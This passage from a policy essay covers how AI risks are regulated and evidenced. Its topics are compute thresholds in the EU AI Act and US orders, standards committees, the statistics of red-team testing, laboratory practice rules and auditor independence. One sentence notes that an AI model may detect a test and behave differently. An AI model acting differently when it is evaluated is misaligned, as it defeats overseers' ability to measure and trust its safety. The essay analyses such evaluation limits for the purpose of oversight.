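Legislators also had to decide which AI models to regulate, and many chose to count the arithmetic operations used in training. For most language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

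That model would be just above the threshold in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer has extra duties, including evaluation, unless it can rebut the presumption. The same model trained on 7 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶, to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in a law on frontier models later that year.

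No finding in computer science shows that models become dangerous at either figure. European negotiators settled on theirs in December 2023, when estimates put only the largest existing models above it. The American figure was higher than the estimates for any model then available, so it was aimed at the next generation. Policymakers in both places wanted to cover the most capable models without burdening everyone else, and a developer could count operations before testing anything.

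Jasanoff's idea of co-production, that people's ways of knowing the world and of governing it form together, helps explain what happened afterwards. Once the thresholds were law, developers had a reason to keep records of operations, lawyers needed rules for counting them, and the European Commission published guidance on this in 2025. Researchers now sort models by a quantity that matters partly because legislators chose it. A "model with systemic risk" is therefore a legal category as well as a technical description.

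The thresholds focus attention on expensive training runs and the few companies that can afford them. They largely miss small models trained on a larger model's answers, and the extra computing a model uses while working on a question. They also don't measure how many people use a model or for what. Biden's order partly addressed one of these gaps by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

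Casper and colleagues agree that computing power can be a poor proxy for risk, but they defend using it to trigger registration and similar duties, at least until governments can evaluate risks well themselves. That seems right, since a wrongly included developer would mostly face paperwork. A ban at 10²⁵ operations would be much harder to defend. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, says officials should also ask who is most vulnerable to a technology and how its costs and benefits fall on different groups, neither of which can be determined from a count of operations.

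### European standards for AI

The EU AI Act leaves many technical details to standards bodies. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that the Act offers little guidance on what this means, so providers have to work out much of it themselves. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act relies on harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from European standards organisations. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law.

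CEN and CENELEC, two of those organisations, gave the job to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. Its subjects include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. National standards bodies send delegates and vote on the drafts. Many delegates work for companies or consultancies, which can pay for the hours that committee work takes. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part through European associations, but they cannot vote and usually have fewer staff.

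The international counterpart is SC 42, a committee created in 2017 by the global standards bodies ISO and IEC. It has published standards on AI vocabulary and on how organisations should manage their AI systems. CEN can adopt ISO standards under a cooperation arrangement called the Vienna Agreement, and doing so would have saved JTC 21 time. But ISO's general approach to risk covers anything that might affect an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Biased loan software, for example, might pose little risk to a bank but a serious risk to an applicant. JTC 21 therefore had to write some standards of its own.

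The Commission had asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, and the committee missed the deadline. It had to get many countries to agree on subjects where engineers had little settled practice. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure so that some drafts could skip a final vote, which saved time but gave members one less chance to object. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models began separately, on August 2, 2025.

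Salter's account fits JTC 21's work well. When the committee defines adequate human oversight, it has to decide how much protection a job applicant gets and how much an employer pays for it. Engineers can report how often a human reviewer catches a program's errors, but they have no special authority to decide how many missed errors are acceptable.

Formal standards bodies at least have rules about membership and consensus. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and governments often talk about AI evaluations as if they were developed under such rules, when the evaluator may be the company selling the model. They think this shifts authority from specialists in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection to AI developers. For example, a model's good score on the bar exam can make its developer look like an authority on legal work.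 The criticism applies more to companies' own benchmarks than to NIST's draft guide, which was open to public comment.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU AI Act also creates an advisory body much like those that Jasanoff studied, a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI providers. They advise the EU AI Office on general-purpose models and help it develop evaluation methods. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed adding a group of independent researchers, possibly within the panel, to keep evaluation standards up to date. They worried that fixed standards would soon fall behind the models.

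The panel can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to demand documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to.

This gives the EU a way to deal with some models that the computing threshold misses. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations proved unusually good at hacking, the panel could say so. The panel would still have to judge what makes a risk "concrete", much as the EPA's advisers had to judge what made a health effect "adverse". The EPA's experience suggests that the office should discuss such terms with the panel early, before a disputed alert forces each side to defend its own reading.

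### National habits of judging evidence

Countries also differ in how they expect officials to prove a claim. Jasanoff calls a society's accepted ways of testing public claims its civic epistemology. In a 2005 comparison of biotechnology policy, she found that Americans tended to trust claims that had survived open argument, often in court and often based on numbers. The British put more trust in experienced people with a record of public service. Germans favoured committees that represented the main institutions and interests.

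Such differences can affect how regulators treat the same chemical. For years the EPA assumed that any dose of dioxin, a highly toxic pollutant, carried some cancer risk, while European and Canadian regulators assumed that low doses were safe. Common rules may not remove these differences. Rothstein, Irwin and colleagues (1999) found in *Regulatory Science, Europeanization, and the Control of Agrochemicals* that British pesticide regulation kept its own institutional practices and relationships of trust under a supposedly harmonised European system.

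The British and European approaches to AI fit this pattern fairly well. The UK relies on a respected expert institute, which gets access to models through its relationships with developers. The EU relies on written duties, standards committees with national delegations, and a formally appointed panel. The American approach fits less well. Lawsuits and public comments on NIST's drafts match the expected pattern of open argument, but the government's classified hacking benchmark does not. National security and the fact that most leading developers are American may explain more of the current American system than civic epistemology does.

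These habits can change. In the dioxin case, an international scientific meeting concluded that the chemical must bind to a receptor in the cell before it does harm. That gave the EPA grounds to start revising its assumption about low doses, which brought it closer to the European position.

### Why negotiated standards can still differ in quality

The sociologist John Abraham writes, in a passage that Nerlich quotes, that social and political factors heavily influence regulatory science but that it isn't "simply politics by another name". He rejects the conclusion that when experts negotiate their standards, whoever has more power wins.

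The EPA's research on carbon monoxide supports Abraham. After reviewers found problems in studies by one of the agency's consultants, the EPA asked the Health Effects Institute, which it funded jointly with the car industry, to repeat the work. The institute ran a study at several centres and published it in 1989. According to Jasanoff, the results caused no political controversy, although they mattered for policy. People with opposed interests could apparently recognise that the new study was better.

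The dispute over Alar, a chemical used by apple growers, was messier. EPA staff wanted to withdraw it because it had caused tumours in animal tests, but the agency's scientific advisers said the tests were too flawed to estimate risk from. The EPA asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for new studies, which apparently confirmed that Alar caused cancer in animals. The staff were right about the chemical, though the advisers may still have been right that the first tests were flawed. Values determined how long people could go on eating treated apples while the EPA waited for the new studies, but not what those studies found.

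Officials could check the computing thresholds in the same way. Suppose they tested 40 models, half of them above 10²⁵ operations. If they found dangerous hacking ability in 15 of the larger models and 2 of the smaller ones, the threshold would be a useful guide. If they found it in 15 of the larger and 12 of the smaller, the threshold would be a poor one. Even in the first case, officials would have to decide whether missing 2 dangerous models was acceptable, which testing can't settle.

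## What AI tests can establish and who should produce the evidence

An official who uses hacking tests to check a computing threshold has to trust that the tests identify the dangerous models. Doctors once trusted a measurement that seemed obviously right, until a trial showed that they had been harming their patients.

### Extra heartbeats and deaths

People who survive a heart attack often have extra, badly timed heartbeats, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress these beats, treating the beats as a surrogate endpoint for survival.

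The US government funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), in which researchers counted deaths. They first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats, then randomly assigned the patients for whom it worked to either the drug or a placebo. They stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, in 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

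Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die than patients with few, but suppressing the beats didn't remove that risk, and the drugs could themselves cause fatal rhythms. An AI safety score could mislead in the same way. Models that refuse more of a benchmark's dangerous requests may be safer on average, but training a model to refuse those particular requests may not reduce misuse at all.

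### Whether a better score means a better outcome

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) studies this problem for companies that keep changing an AI product. Suppose a new version of a customer support chatbot scores higher on an internal test. The company could run an A/B test, giving the old version to some customers and the new one to others, but that takes time. To skip the A/B test safely, the company needs evidence that changes in the internal test score predict changes in the real outcome, a property called trial-level surrogacy. It can get this evidence only from a record of similar past changes, with the effects of each on both the test score and the real outcome.

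Measurement error makes the relationship in such a record look weaker than it is. Suppose the true squared correlation between the two effects is 0.6. True effects on the test score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 0.8 of the observed variance comes from true effects. True effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and error adds 0.09, so only half of that observed variance comes from true effects. The company will see a squared correlation of about 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, and might discard a useful test. If it knows the error variances, it can subtract them from the observed variances and get an estimate close to 0.6.

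Even at 0.6, the test score wouldn't replace many A/B tests. In Schultzberg's example, a company that accepts a 10 percent risk of being wrong can use the test score alone to release 14 percent of its changes and reject another 6 percent. It still has to try the other 80 percent on customers.

Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 experiments from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The corrected squared correlation was 0.023, so the method sent all 183 changes to a live test. A clear headline needn't attract clicks, and the result shows that a poorly chosen test can predict poorly even when it is measured precisely. But experiments on headlines provide little evidence about how well AI safety tests predict harm.

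A regulator who built a similar record could make two mistakes that Schultzberg describes. One is to pool unlike cases. Two measures can be unrelated within each of two groups and still show a squared correlation of 0.81 when the groups are combined. For example, large models might score higher on a hacking test and also feature in more attacks simply because more people use them. The other is to stop checking the models the test clears, since nobody would then notice if the test stopped working. A regulator could avoid this by fully examining a random sample of cleared models.

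Developers also respond to tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers and 13 benchmarks. Hiding the benchmark questions brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. The simulation depends on many assumptions about what users want, and the researchers offer it only as a source of hypotheses.

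A company can find out whether a support chatbot's score predicts the outcome by collecting results from enough A/B tests. It's much harder to find out whether a score predicts attacks on hospitals, because officials can't release a dangerous model to a random half of the country and investigators may not know which model an attacker used. Uplift studies measure something closer to the outcome than benchmarks do, but a volunteer's performance in a laboratory is still a surrogate for what a criminal would do.

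### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Rare harms are a problem even for a test that measures the right thing. The physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the term "trans-science" for factual questions that science cannot answer. The main example in his 1972 paper *Science and Trans-Science* concerns mice and X-rays.

A dose of 30 roentgens doubles the rate of mutations in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about one two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by half a percent. Standard-setting bodies had accepted roughly that yearly dose for people, so it mattered whether the prediction was right. But Weinberg calculated that detecting the increase directly would take about 8 billion mice for 95 percent confidence, and 195 million for 60 percent.

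A reply in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that scientific methods can never answer with questions that scientists couldn't answer with what they knew at the time. In AI regulation, more testing won't settle how much risk a government should accept for the sake of cheaper software, but a better method might one day reveal a dangerous ability that testers now miss.

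Experience can also answer a question that no experiment could. A later chapter on the subject, *Science and Its Limits*, considers the chance that a nuclear reactor's core melts. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the world's light-water reactors ran for about 1,500 reactor-years without another melt. If the chance of a melt were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the probability of having none in that time would be 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or 22 percent. This record was therefore modest evidence that the true chance was lower. It couldn't rule out an accident with a new cause, and in 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three light-water reactors at Fukushima.

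AI companies gain experience much faster, since a popular model may answer millions of requests a day. But they may never learn that an answer helped someone do harm, and they often replace a model within months.

### What 520 clean answers show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much an official should conclude when testers try many harmful prompts and the model never gives a harmful answer. The calculation compares two possibilities. In one, the model gives harmful answers at a worrying rate, p₁. In the other, it does so at an acceptable rate, p₀, which Kaur sets at half of p₁. After n clean answers, the official should multiply the odds that the model has the worrying rate by the likelihood ratio

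[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model fails on none of them, and an official started at even odds between a worrying failure rate and one half as high. If the worrying rate is 1 percent, this result is only (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.07, times as likely at the worrying rate as at the lower one. The official should now put the chance of the worrying rate at about 7 percent. If the worrying rate is 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

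| Worrying rate of harmful answers | Chance that a model with this rate gives 520 clean answers | Official's belief in this rate afterwards, starting from 50% | Clean answers needed to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 44% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 49% | 92,097 |

The last column shows where a value judgement enters. An official who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, should want those odds cut a hundredfold. One who thinks it is 10 times as bad needs only a tenfold cut, which takes 458 clean answers at the 1 percent rate. Statisticians can calculate the number of prompts only after someone has decided how much worse one mistake is than the other.

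Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an example of the most that testers could feasibly run. At that size, a test with no failures can't even halve the odds that a model fails at a worrying rate if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. That is still a high rate for a catastrophic harm. A model that gave one catastrophic answer per million requests would give 100 a day if it received 100 million requests daily.

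The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent trials, but benchmark prompts often aren't. Writers tend to produce variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide roughly as much information as 274 independent prompts. The prompts may also differ from what users ask. A model, unlike a drug, may also detect a test and behave differently.

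Skilled red-teamers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's methods succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign would then cut the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the methods also succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failed campaign would cut the odds by only a third. To measure its actual rates, a team would have to test its methods on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. Kaur notes that developers almost never report such figures.

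Testing can give good evidence that an AI system doesn't cause a given harm as often as once in a hundred prompts. For much rarer harms, officials will need either red-teaming with a known success rate or other evidence, such as evidence that safeguards are secure and results from monitoring after release.

### When companies produce the science

Companies have the best access to their own products, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. In 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies set up a research committee. The committee funded real science, much of it on the general biology of cancer, and the companies cited the unfinished research as a reason to treat whether smoking causes cancer as an open question. An internal tobacco document from 1969 included the line "Doubt is our product." In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies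 had deceived the public for decades.

A company can also keep good evidence to itself. In 1981 DuPont made apparently sound measurements showing that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. The EPA later accused the company of failing to report these and other findings, and DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million.

Hiring an outside laboratory isn't enough to ensure reliable evidence. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a contractor in Illinois, was legally independent of the chemical companies, but they were its customers. By common estimates it ran more than a third of American toxicity tests. In 1976 the FDA began to find made-up data in its studies, including rats recorded as dead and later as alive. The EPA found many of the laboratory's pesticide studies invalid, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former laboratory officials of fraud.

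The FDA responded with its Good Laboratory Practice rules, completed in 1978. A laboratory must write a plan before the study, put one named person in charge, keep the raw data and specimens, and have a separate unit check the work. Government inspectors can then trace a number in the final report back to a particular animal on a particular day. In 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted similar principles and a system of mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country follows the principles and the OECD's test guidelines, regulators in the others must accept its data for assessment, so companies don't have to repeat the study in each country.

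These rules make a study traceable, but they don't ensure that the test is relevant. Rats largely resist the birth defects that thalidomide causes in people, so a laboratory could follow every rule in a rat study of the drug and still miss the limb defects. The rules also don't remove the sponsor's influence over what to study. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer had favourable results about 27 percent more often than other studies. The usual checks for bias in how researchers ran the studies didn't explain the difference.

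### Applying the laboratory rules to AI companies

A version of Good Laboratory Practice would improve evaluations that AI companies run themselves. A company would have to write down its test plan beforehand, record the exact model version, and keep every transcript, including those from failed attempts. An inspector could then find out whether the company had run a test twenty times and published only the best result.

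Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older model, as an example of what is missing now. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. In nine such documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

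But good records wouldn't show whether the prompts resembled real attacks. A regulator would still have to ask what the test was for and whether it measured that, as the FDA does before it qualifies a biomarker.

The White House accord relies on outside auditors instead. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed up, and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company hires its own auditor, just as chemical companies hired Industrial Bio-Test. In a comment quoted by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that AI companies may avoid rigorous auditors and hire superficial ones.

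### Who brings evidence to regulators

Companies can also influence regulators through the evidence they submit on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies' comments contained less technical material than other commenters' did, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with it. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did.

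Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work either. The 38 organisations that accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities.

This is decent evidence against one form of capture, but it doesn't rule out capture. A count of citations doesn't measure how good the sources are or whether officials acted on them. Companies can also lobby in private, pay for academic research, and decide which researchers get access to their models. Such a study would have missed the problem in the DuPont case, because it can't count documents that a company never submits.

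### Whether government testers are independent

A government that runs its own tests doesn't depend on a company for the results, but its testers have interests and superiors of their own. Under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on advanced AI, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The NSA doesn't sell AI models, so it has no commercial reason to overlook a dangerous one. But it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it may want capable hacking models for its own work. The order's benchmark is classified, which keeps the questions out of training data but prevents outside scientists from checking the test.

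CAISSI could in principle publish more, but ABC News reported that it has stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to its science and technology director and the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had already invited to help manage the centre.

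A new reporting line doesn't prove that anyone has changed a result, and White House officials may have good reason to coordinate tests that bear on national security. But if the centre finds a problem with a model that the president wants released, outsiders will have little way to tell whether politics affected the response. Publishing the methods and results, with dangerous details removed, would help more than an assurance of independence.

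Nonprofit evaluators face suspicion as well. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties could influence which harms an evaluator looks for, though they don't make a measurement wrong.

### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

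The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditing firms and assign them to audits, so that AI companies don't choose their own auditors. A strict auditor would therefore have less reason to fear losing future work. AI companies that opted in would pay a fee to fund the system.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives this idea some support. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings, and later paid them for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment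 changed several things at once, it can't show how much random assignment alone mattered. Pollution readings are also easier to check than claims about what an AI model might do.

Testing could be expensive. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) puts the computing cost of one investigation by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, at $400,000, and OpenAI paid for the credits. The computing alone for thirty such investigations would cost $12 million, more than CAISSI's annual budget, which the Associated Press puts at $10 million. IFP, a think tank, put the centre's budget at $15 million and estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do the AI readiness work that the government's AI Action Plan assigned to it. One commenter quoted in the NTIA material lists other expenses, including legal expertise, knowledge of how a system is used, and data labelling. Required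 audits would burden small companies most, because they have less revenue to spread the cost over.

Another problem is that companies would opt in, so a developer that expected a bad audit could stay out unless the government or its customers insisted on one. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which would presumably affect a federal clearinghouse too.

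Officials could try the clearinghouse on a small scale before making it permanent. They could randomly assign auditors to half of a group of evaluations, let the companies choose auditors for the other half, and have a separate team repeat a sample from each half without knowing how the original auditors were selected. If the auditors chosen by companies missed more problems than the assigned ones, that would be a reason to pay for the clearinghouse. If both groups missed the same problems, the money would be better spent on improving the tests.
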